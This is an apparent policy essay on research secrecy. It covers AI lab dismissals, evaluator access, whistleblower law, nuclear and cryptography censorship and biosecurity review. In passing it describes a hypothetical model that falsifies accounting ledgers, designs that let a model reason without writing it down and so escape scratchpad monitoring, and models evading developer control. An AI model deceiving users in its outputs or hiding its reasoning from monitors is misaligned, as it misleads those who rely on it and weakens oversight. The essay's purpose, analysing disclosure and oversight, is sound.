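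It looks suspicious that OpenAI fired three people who had pressed it on the same safety problem. But they were also among the employees most likely to be talking to outside safety researchers, so an honest leak investigation might well have started with them. The vanished messages might have shown a leak or cleared the researchers. A lawyer whom both sides trust could review OpenAI's evidence in confidence and say whether a secret had left the company. Balesni invited OpenAI to write to the three with its specific concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes him predicting that it wouldn't, "because our firing was pretextual".

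The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut off METR. Instead, OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Korbak also warned that his former colleagues had become afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns, which is harder to check. He is not a neutral witness, but the dismissals probably frightened at least some employees.

### When a design is also a safety finding

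A company can usually publish a finding about a model's behaviour without revealing the design that produced it, as in the bookkeeping case. This is much harder when the design makes the model less safe. If a company finds a way for a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down, competitors would like to know that the method works. Evaluators need to know too, because reading the model's written reasoning would catch less misbehaviour.

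The company could publish a measurement and keep the design secret. Suppose it sets up 100 tests in which a model misbehaves, and people reading the scratchpad notice the misbehaviour in 90 of them with the old design but only 60 with the new one. By publishing these two figures, the company would warn the public without revealing how to build the model, though a clever competitor might guess what kind of change caused the drop.

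An evaluator would still want to see the design, because she can't tell from the figures whether the next version will score 55 or 20. She would also want to know whether the company had picked tests on which the new model did unusually well. But the design is what companies are least willing to share. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to ensure that outside groups couldn't see the company's intellectual property. Anthropic withholds model architectures even from METR because it considers them especially likely to leak. If that is right, a company could let one or two vetted specialists read the design on its premises and report only whether it makes the model harder to monitor.

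### Permission to talk to an evaluator

An evaluator can't publish something she never hears about, however good her publication rights are. Suppose 20 employees at a company know about altered ledgers, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning them to her. She then has about a 99% chance of hearing about them. If a colleague's dismissal makes everyone more cautious and each employee's chance of mentioning them falls to 2%, her chance of hearing falls to 33%. If each employee's chance stays at 20% but the company lets her meet only three of them, her chance is 49%.

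Permission matters as much as the right to publish, and employees need to know exactly what that permission covers. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is a reasonable start because, under it, staff should share information unless it belongs to a listed category. Under OpenAI's November agreements, by contrast, employees who aren't on the approved list can't discuss anything of substance with an assessor without OpenAI's knowledge.

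Good rules would also name an approved channel and say who may read the messages. If nobody at the company could read them, the company couldn't use the channel to catch leaks, but if managers could read everything, few employees would use it to complain about managers. One solution is to keep the messages sealed and let an independent person open them only after a specific accusation. OpenAI and the three researchers would then have had a record to refer to in their dispute.

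### The case for keeping secrets

Companies are right that free sharing would expose them to competitors. In November 2026, OpenAI accused Apple in court of learning about an unreleased device from a man who worked at OpenAI for six months before returning to Apple (The Straits Times, *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*). Apple had sued OpenAI in July over the alleged theft of Apple's secrets. Both claims are still allegations, but they show how much damage one employee could do.

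A large company also has many employees who could wrongly decide that a design is safe to share. If each of 1,000 employees independently has a 0.1% chance of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them shares the design is about 63%. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom and colleagues described using laboratories rather than employees.

A company that can't trust its staff to keep secrets will probably tell them less. It might confine discussion of new designs to the people who build them. Safety researchers would then hear about a dangerous design too late to object. Balesni was able to argue against less readable designs in front of the chief scientist because OpenAI allowed a fairly large group to discuss them.

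This is a strong argument against letting every employee publish whatever worries them, but a weaker one against letting them talk to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and can't pass the design to a competitor without breaking it. Companies that harshly punish such conversations may also cause the silence they fear, because employees who expect an investigation will tell each other less too.

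### What California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, mainly requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information. It also protects some employees who report dangers, even when nobody has broken the law. Under the whistleblower section, which FindLaw reproduces, and the definitions set out in LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an employee has to meet three conditions:

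- **Her job:** she must be responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of "critical safety incidents", such as a model escaping control and injuring someone. LawAI thinks this probably includes most people whose work relates to AI safety. It doesn't include contractors or outside evaluators.
- **The danger:** she must have reasonable cause to believe there is a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. In the law, this means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.
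- **Whom she tells:** she may go to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a covered job with the authority to investigate or correct the problem.

The bookkeeping researcher would not meet the second condition, because a few thousand false ledgers are unlikely to cost anyone $1 billion in a single incident. Even if her finding were about a biological weapon, she would not meet the third condition if she told an evaluator or the public. The public isn't among the law's permitted recipients, although Tech Policy Press' *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* describes the law as protecting employees who "warn the public".

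California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, whatever her job, who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or to someone at the company who can deal with it. SB 53 makes this protection more useful because it forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. An employee who knows that her company's safety report is false can therefore tell the Attorney General. That ban doesn't help her if the report is accurate but omits the ledgers.

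Federal trade secret law has a similar limit. It protects someone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law, but a worrying design may not be illegal.

The strongest part of SB 53 is its burden of proof. An employee only has to show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway. Balesni's messages to Greenblatt wouldn't qualify as protected reports, but his warnings to a senior executive might. He would still have to convince a court that the designs posed a specific danger, which could be difficult because his proposal was about what companies might do in future.

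The official penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which LawAI rightly considers too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lawsuit for damages would be a bigger threat. Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. An employee can use this channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she is protected from retaliation only if she also had reasonable cause to believe it. She might therefore follow the channel's rules and still have no claim if the company identified her and retaliated.

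### The federal bill

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress with five colleagues from both parties, would protect more people and more kinds of report. It would cover contractors and former staff. They could report illegal conduct, security failures that could let someone steal an advanced AI system, and any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The danger wouldn't have to meet a threshold number of deaths. A company couldn't use a contract to take these rights away, and a worker who won her case could get her job back, with double back pay.

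The bill would therefore protect some findings that reveal no violation of law, but probably not the altered ledgers, since false accounts rarely endanger public safety. Its list of recipients is also limited:

| If the employee tells | SB 53 | Federal bill, if it passes |
|---|---|---|
| A superior, or someone at the company with authority to fix the problem | Protected | Protected |
| A regulator or law enforcement agency | Protected if it is California's Attorney General or a federal authority | Protected |
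| A member of Congress | Not named | Protected |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected | Not protected |
| A journalist or the public | Not protected | Not protected |

The bill might also do little to protect evaluators. It defines an employer as someone who pays for work, and METR takes no payment for its evaluations. An evaluator who stays independent by refusing a developer's money could therefore have less protection than one who accepts it.

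Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That needn't hurt the bill, because three of its six original Senate sponsors are Democrats.

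Sayidali and colleagues want Congress to widen the protections before passing them. One useful change would be to let employees report dangers to evaluators who have signed confidentiality agreements with the company. The law would need to define "evaluator" strictly so that a competitor's consultants couldn't claim to be evaluators.

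## State secrecy: nuclear physics and cryptography

An employee who shares a company's secret can lose her job. If the secret concerns national security, she can go to prison, and in some cases an outsider who worked it out alone can too. Governments have relied on three methods to control publication, and American physicists and cryptographers have experienced all three. Under voluntary restraint, scientists and editors agree to hold papers back. Classification makes information officially secret, so that people with access to it commit a crime by passing it on. Prior restraint is a government order that forbids publication in advance.

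### Szilard's appeal for silence

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began working in 1933 on the idea of a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles from one atomic nucleus break up other nuclei. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Weart used letters, cables and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep the subject secret. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. British physicists thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they found scientific secrecy abhorrent.

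In December 1938, chemists in Germany found that neutrons could split uranium. A chain reaction was possible only if each split released enough new neutrons. At least half of them would have to split another nucleus to keep the reaction going if each split released two, but only 29% if it released three and a half. Whoever measured the number of neutrons released per split would therefore know how seriously to take the idea of a bomb.

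Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French research, on 2 February 1939. He suggested that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject, and said he would cable if his colleagues in New York agreed on anything. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist there, had answered "Nuts!" when Szilard first raised the idea of secrecy, and didn't mention it when he wrote to Joliot about uranium two days after Szilard's letter. No cable came, so in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

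By the end of March, Szilard and his friends had a detailed plan. Physicists would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had made a discovery first, but the editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to help, as did a rival group in Washington. Fermi disliked the plan but accepted a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold his papers.

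Joliot refused because he believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact promoted, as far as he knew, by two refugees. If others published first, his team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union, and he thought a bomb was many years away. The French had also seen a news release wrongly claiming that the Washington group had already announced the same discovery. Szilard explained by cable that the group had found a different and harmless kind of neutron, but Joliot decided to publish anyway.

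Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the American government's official history of the bomb, attributes Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that had been sent before everyone joined the agreement. Weart's explanation is better supported, since the French cable refers to the news release.

On 22 April, Joliot's team published an estimate that each split nucleus released three to four neutrons. The true figure is about two and a half, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries. Joliot acted reasonably on what he knew, but his decision shows that one laboratory could undo such a pact for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse.

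### Breit's committee of 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on nuclear fission (the splitting of nuclei), but Americans continued. The physicist Leo Szilard asked a government committee to act, and in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already withheld his own paper on how to build a reactor, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was in proof. He recognised that withholding work was a lot to ask of young physicists with no reputation, and proposed a fund to compensate them.

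Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, made the restraint systematic. He became chairman of a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, a body of scientists, and asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Breit and his colleagues circulated the papers by mail, cleared harmless ones for publication and shared the rest with only a few researchers. He expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the physicists controlled all American publication on fission, without government involvement.

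The most important secret may have been a measurement by Anderson and Fermi, which Fermi's university had persuaded him not to publish that spring. It showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could slow them down in a reactor, which makes them better at splitting uranium. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never obtained enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing the measurement might have changed the course of the war.

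Secrecy also misled America's future allies. British scientists followed the exiled French team in favouring deuterium, and Weart thinks publishing the American figure could have changed their approach too.

A voluntary system also depends on authors recognising that their work is dangerous. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had made a new element, neptunium. They hadn't noticed that this was the first step towards plutonium, the material used in the Nagasaki bomb. Louis Turner at Princeton had just agreed to withhold a paper that predicted the later steps. Physicists as far away as Britain protested angrily against the letter, which helped Breit win support for his committee.

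### What Flerov noticed

In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously. In early 1942, while serving in the Soviet air force, Flerov went to a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response, and noticed that the leading researchers had stopped publishing on fission. He inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

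Flerov could infer something from the silence because he knew who had been working on fission and how much they used to publish, as in the economists' models of disclosure. But the same silence would have misled him in the summer of 1940, when physicists had imposed it themselves and the government was still doing very little. His letter's influence is also uncertain, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about the bomb.

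A censor can make the absence of sensitive papers less revealing by steadily approving harmless ones on the same subject. That requires reviewers who can tell which papers are harmless, and the neptunium letter shows that even a paper's authors may not know.

### The "born secret" rule and *The Progressive*

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and its 1954 replacement, information about how to design nuclear weapons or produce their materials is secret from the moment anyone creates it. No official has to decide that it is sensitive, as one must for ordinary classification, and the law applies even to authors who never had access to government secrets. An amateur who worked out a bomb design from library books could break the law by publishing it. The information stays secret indefinitely unless the government declassifies it.

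In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works by Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to stop publication (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*). Judge Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March after hearing both sides (Warren 1979, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*).

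Later that month, Warren made a last plea for the magazine to censor itself. When that failed, he granted an injunction against the article. A newspaper report, *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb*, described this as the first time an American court had in effect censored the press. Warren ruled that the article threatened grave, direct, immediate and irreparable harm. He took that test from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War.

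The government struggled to protect the supposed secret because other people could find the same public sources. According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, physicists at the Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing sources that revealed it. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. The department also classified a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, summarising what he had learned about the bomb from public sources. One newspaper printed Hansen's letter in September and several others threatened to. The government then dropped the case, an appeals court cancelled the injunction and the magazine published the article.

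By then, The Harvard Crimson reported, the case had lasted six months and cost *The Progressive* $150,000 in legal fees. The article could still have been harmful, since a good summary of scattered facts can save a bomb-maker time. But the injunction applied to only one magazine, and by classifying the letters the government confirmed to everyone else that they were worth reading. Because the government dropped the case, no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

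### Secrecy orders on inventions

American law also lets the government keep a private inventor's patent application secret. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025), a notice from the US Patent and Trademark Office, describes the process under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. If the head of an interested agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it indefinitely.

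The latest official count is 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of the 2024 fiscal year, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The government issued 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and lifted 40. At 40 a year, lifting all the existing orders would take about 160 years. *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent law, gives a total of 6,543 for 2025, but the Patent Office's published figures end with 2024.

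These totals exaggerate the effect on independent researchers. Most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, and 145 of the new ones were the mildest type, which mainly controls exports. Private inventors received 76 orders in the five years to 2024, but none in 2024 itself. The statistics don't divide the orders by subject, so they can't show whether any concern AI.

Inventors who receive a secrecy order have little chance of overturning it. The Patent Office forwards petitions to lift an order to the defence agency responsible, and expects only five a year. An inventor who loses can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but may not know what to argue. The current list of sensitive subjects is secret, as Nestor (2026) points out in a law student article, *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*. The government did release the 1971 list, which included solar generators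 and inflatable boats.

Inventors can also claim compensation, but Nestor cites a 1980 congressional report that called this right "more illusory than real". The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* records one settlement, for $63,000 in 2015. If inventors argue that an order violates their freedom of speech, a court may decide that there is nothing left to rule on once the government lifts the order. Nestor wants Congress to preserve their right to sue.

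The Act also has a large gap, because it applies only to people who seek a patent. American inventors can publish up to a year before they apply, and a secrecy order comes too late once an invention is on the internet. The Act would not apply to an AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret.

### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

Until the 1970s, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, had little competition in American cryptography. Then university researchers began to publish powerful methods, including ways for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published some of this work and was about to hold a symposium on it. He warned that IEEE members might be violating the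 law on weapons exports.

A lecture in an American university could count as an export because foreigners might be in the audience. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the government applied this reasoning to academic meetings. The IEEE held its symposium anyway, according to the Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), but professors presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would defend the speakers if necessary. The government took no action, but Meyer's letter had affected who spoke. The NSA's director denied trying to suppress the research, citing a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

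The next attempt was official. In October 1977, the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device that one of its professors, George Davida, had invented. Six months later, the government issued him a secrecy order. The university's chancellor protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June 1978.

Another group of inventors had received a secrecy order that spring. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, the Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible. Government files later showed that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the NSA was responsible for the order, so the inventors had been trying to persuade the wrong agency. They took their story to the journal *Science* in September, and the government lifted the order the next month. Both cases suggest that publicity worked better than the formal appeal, though this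 is little help to inventors without a university or journalist to support them.

The NSA then sought a law to restrict cryptography papers. When Congress didn't pass one, the agency turned to voluntary review, according to The Encryption Compendium. A study group convened by the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended the system in February 1981. Authors would send the NSA their manuscripts, and the agency would ask for changes or omissions and explain them as far as it could without revealing secrets. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser from names put forward by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee's advice wasn't binding, so the author could still publish. Davida sat on the study group and dissented because he opposed even voluntary restraints.

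The system let the NSA comment on papers but not block them. An author's employer, however, could withhold a paper if the NSA objected. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. Xerox, which had other business with the government to consider, agreed. A tenured professor could have refused more easily. A copy of the paper reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

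### Bernstein's code and Directive 189

Export law still gave the government a stronger means of control. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. In 1993 the State Department told him that he needed a licence, as if he were exporting arms. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled that computer source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999. It objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not review their refusals.

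That September the appeals court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government relaxed its export rules in January 2000, before any rehearing, and a judge dismissed the rest of the case in 2003. As with *The Progressive*, the government retreated before a higher court could settle the question. The *Bernstein* opinion therefore doesn't bind other judges, though it is a good guide to what judges dislike about such systems.

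The government had already accepted a clearer limit on secrecy in fundamental research. The National Academies' 1982 study concluded that "security through secrecy" would discourage science and eventually weaken American technology. In September 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189, which made classification the means of controlling federally funded fundamental research. Unclassified results would remain unrestricted unless a statute restricted them. Agencies were to decide whether a project needed classification before awarding the grant, so researchers could turn down secret work instead of learning later that they couldn't publish it.

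The directive doesn't cover most research at AI companies, because the companies fund it themselves. The directive protects fundamental research, which it defines as work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, in contrast to proprietary research. A company that stops publishing therefore makes its work less like the research the directive protects.

These controls differ most in who can challenge them and when they end:

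| Control | Who decided | Who could appeal | What stayed secret, and for how long | Cost to science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breit's committee | Physicists | Nobody formally, though cooperation was voluntary | Sensitive fission papers, mostly until after the war | Delayed credit, and allies on the wrong track |
| "Born secret" rule | Congress, with officials deciding what to release | A publisher, in court | Nuclear weapons information, until declassified | Legal risk even for work from public sources |
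| Secrecy orders | The agency that wants secrecy | The inventor, to that agency and then the Secretary of Commerce | The invention, for renewable one-year terms | Lost patents and little compensation |
| NSA's voluntary review | The author, after the NSA's comments | The author, to an advisory committee | Whatever the author agreed to omit | Delay, and pressure through employers |
| Export licences | The State Department, later the Commerce Department | The applicant, with poor access to courts | Encryption code and technical data, until licensed | Researchers unsure what they could say or post |
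| Directive 189 | The funding agency, before the grant | The researcher could decline the grant | Classified projects, until declassified | Small for research that remains open |

### Pre-publication review for AI

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) asks how governments could check that nobody was breaking an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, and considers state review of AI papers as part of that effort. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private. The agreement would ban some research, though Scher leaves open exactly what.

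Pre-publication review is one of 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue. Before publishing, organisations and researchers likely to do banned work would have to send their results to an international authority, which would check, perhaps with automated classifiers, that the work was permitted. They might also have to register their plans before starting. Scher cites the Atomic Energy Act and the Invention Secrecy Act as precedents. He warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms to suppress legitimate research, and that some may prove undesirable.

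His brief description of the review includes no deadline, no written reasons and no appeal. An international authority might not answer to American courts, but the objections in Bernstein's case would apply equally to it. The authority would also need people who could tell whether a paper was dangerous, and many of them would work for the companies under review or their competitors.

Review could also deprive the authority of useful evidence. Scher recommends that it monitor public AI research for signs of forbidden work, as nuclear inspectors do with scientific literature. Flerov could draw a conclusion from missing papers because physicists had been publishing freely until shortly before. If every laboratory had to wait for clearance, an outsider couldn't tell whether papers were missing because of a secret project or a slow review.

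### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Nuclear secrecy began under unusually favourable conditions. Weart found that in early 1939 only the groups in Paris and New York were running the crucial neutron experiment, and that nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor's office. Later, a country also needed scarce materials and enormous factories to turn the published physics into a bomb.

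AI research involves far more people and is easier to start. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to the most advanced systems. He cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s, a chip common in AI data centres. That is more than most people own but too little for any known method to detect reliably. Researchers can also post papers online without an editor's approval, so no one could now control publication by writing to a few journals, as Breit did.

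The comparison works better for results that depend on large-scale experiments. Many ideas that succeed in small tests fail in large models, and only a few companies can afford to find out which ones. A government could supervise those companies more easily than it could supervise every university. But the companies already keep their most valuable designs secret, so a rule against publishing designs would probably change less for them than for universities.

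Breit's committee also had a different aim from the agreement Scher has in mind, which is supposed to stop the research itself. The committee hid results from Germany while American research continued, and did nothing to prevent the bomb. Reviewing papers can't stop research, because a company could comply fully by publishing nothing and continuing its work. Scher therefore combines review with whistleblowers, inspections and control of computer chips.

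The physicists were also withholding facts about nature, such as how many neutrons carbon absorbs. Few members of the public could have used such a fact to protect themselves, and no company would have lost customers over it. By contrast, a finding that a model falsifies accounts is useful to everyone who relies on the model. A rule that made all information about advanced AI secret from the moment it was created would cover that finding as well as instructions for building dangerous systems. It would also give the company in the ledger case an excuse for silence, since its lawyer could tell customers that the law forbade her to discuss the matter.

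A narrow rule would avoid most of these problems. The government could list the kinds of technical detail that need review, exclude evidence of faults in products already on sale, and let a company publish if the government hadn't responded within, say, 30 days. A company that still didn't publish couldn't blame the government.

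## Dangerous biology: editors, funders and advisory boards

The American government first tried to control dangerous findings in biology by advising journals on what to leave out. It now relies more on refusing to fund dangerous experiments. Two papers about bird flu, submitted to journals in 2011, were the main cause of this change.

### Two bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it didn't spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it ever could. Two teams funded by the US government altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

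Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* quotes him calling the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", a phrase the press eagerly repeated. He submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

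Both papers then went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government on research that people could misuse. Accounts differ on who sent them. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* names the journals' editors, while Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, names government officials. The board couldn't stop a journal from publishing. According to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*, scientists had never before faced the withholding of publicly funded results after submission, so the board had no precedent to follow.

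In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. It wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could become transmissible between mammals, but it didn't want to give an attacker the method. In Bostrom's terms, it would have published the idea and withheld the data. Officials and scientists with a legitimate need would have received the missing details privately. A secondary concern was accidents in laboratories that tried to repeat the work.

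The editors held the papers while the argument continued. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed to pause this kind of research for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year.

### Why the board changed its mind

At a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in Geneva in February, 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries signed a letter calling for full publication. A few days later, the US government asked the board to look at revised versions of the papers, according to *One Study, Two Paths*.

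The board met on 29 and 30 March, questioned both authors and heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's once he had clarified some scientific points.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) sets out both sides' reasons. The majority thought the papers wouldn't help anyone do harm in the near future, because the altered viruses didn't seem both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. It also thought the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and that other countries might cooperate less if America appeared to be hiding information they needed. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's virus probably did have both properties. They doubted the findings would help much, since the virus might evolve differently in nature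 and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a fast-spreading strain in time.

The members had read the same manuscript and still disagreed about what it showed. If each of the 18 voters had independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance of six or more being wrong would have been less than 1%. So either the question was much harder than that assumes, or the members also disagreed about how much risk to accept. The 12 to 6 vote is weak support for a claim that the paper was safe.

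In *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*, Kawaoka told Scientific American that the board had come to understand the work's value for public health. Ken Berns, a board member, gave a more practical reason in *One Study, Two Paths*: "they found out they couldn't make redaction work". No international system existed for sending the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The board's written findings support both explanations, since they cite new information and describe a "critical need" for a way to share sensitive results.

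Building such a system in three months would have been hard. Someone had to decide which foreign laboratories could be trusted, check who was asking for the details, and stop recipients from passing them on. The board noted that many of the open questions were legal. Under Directive 189, unclassified results like these were normally unrestricted, and the law didn't clearly provide for the limited sharing the board was asking for.

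The Dutch government had more power over Fouchier than the American board did. It treated his manuscript as sensitive technology and required him to get an export licence before sending the revised version abroad. He applied under protest and received the licence in late April, months after *Science* had received the original manuscript. The US health secretary accepted the board's advice on 20 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

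### Moving the decision to the grant

The board concluded that someone should identify such problems early in a project, not when a manuscript was ready to print. By December 2011, Fouchier had already described his work at a conference, and editors and reviewers had read the details. The viruses also existed by then, so a laboratory accident was possible whether or not the paper was redacted.

The board had proposed a system of earlier review in 2007, but successive administrations left it without an official response until the bird flu dispute, as *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* recounts. The government then issued its first policy on 29 March 2012, the day the board met to reconsider the papers. Others followed:

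| Year | What brought a project under special review | Who reviewed it |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | One of 15 listed germs or toxins, together with one of seven listed effects | The agency that would pay |
| 2013 | Making H5N1 able to spread through the air between mammals | The health department, above the paying agency |
| 2014 | The same as in 2012 | The researchers' own institution as well |
| 2017 | Enhancing a germ so that it would probably spread widely among people and make many seriously ill | The health department, above the paying agency |
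| 2024 | A broader range of experiments | The agency, with higher-level review for the riskiest projects |
| 2026 | Any biological agent and one of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could follow | A single government-wide body, with an outright funding ban for the clearest cases |

The 2012 policy would have flagged both bird flu projects when the researchers first applied for funding. Under the 2013 rules, researchers could get funding only if they expected to share their results broadly. The 2017 guidance instead called for results to be "responsibly communicated", which let a funder plan for some secrecy before the experiment began. A scientist who disliked those terms could turn down the grant.

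Some researchers objected that nobody can know in advance what an experiment will produce. Epstein answers that waiting for the result makes no sense when the review is meant to decide whether to do the experiment. He is right, but reviewers who rely on predictions will approve some projects that turn out to be dangerous and refuse some that would have been harmless.

Reviewers may see very few projects. Epstein found that the health department reviewed only four proposals under its 2017 framework in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous part of another and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create the kind of germ the framework covered. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition. But if most of them were right, the department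 missed nearly all the research it was supposed to review.

### Arguments over definitions

"Gain-of-function" research gives an organism new or stronger properties, many of them harmless. In July 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who ran the US institute for infectious diseases, shouted at each other at a Senate hearing over whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had paid for such research in Wuhan. Epstein attributes this part of their quarrel to different uses of the term, which Paul applied to any work that made a virus more harmful and Fauci applied only to work that required special review.

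A list of germs is easier to apply than a definition based on what a germ could do, but it misses any germ nobody thought to include. A definition can cover those germs but leaves more to the reviewer's judgement. The May 2024 policy widened the range of experiments under review, though Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that it was narrower than an earlier proposal. The policy also dropped a safeguard that Epstein considers important. Earlier rules had allowed researchers to make a dangerous germ only if something like it could plausibly cause a pandemic anyway. Without that condition, a laboratory could create a threat that would never otherwise have existed, to study how to defend against it.

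In May 2025, President Trump ordered a broader definition of dangerous biological research and a new policy within months. Experts thought the wording could also stop fairly safe studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Reason (2025) reported in September that the deadlines had passed without a policy.

### The July 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, released in late July 2026, bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. If a project might fall under the ban, an independent body must review it first, normally within 90 days.

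Scientists must declare in writing whether their proposals involve such research. The review body may audit up to 25% of the negative declarations each year. If an experiment turns dangerous unexpectedly, the scientist must stop and report it within 24 hours. Failing to recognise and report it can lead to the loss of up to five years of federal funding for biology.

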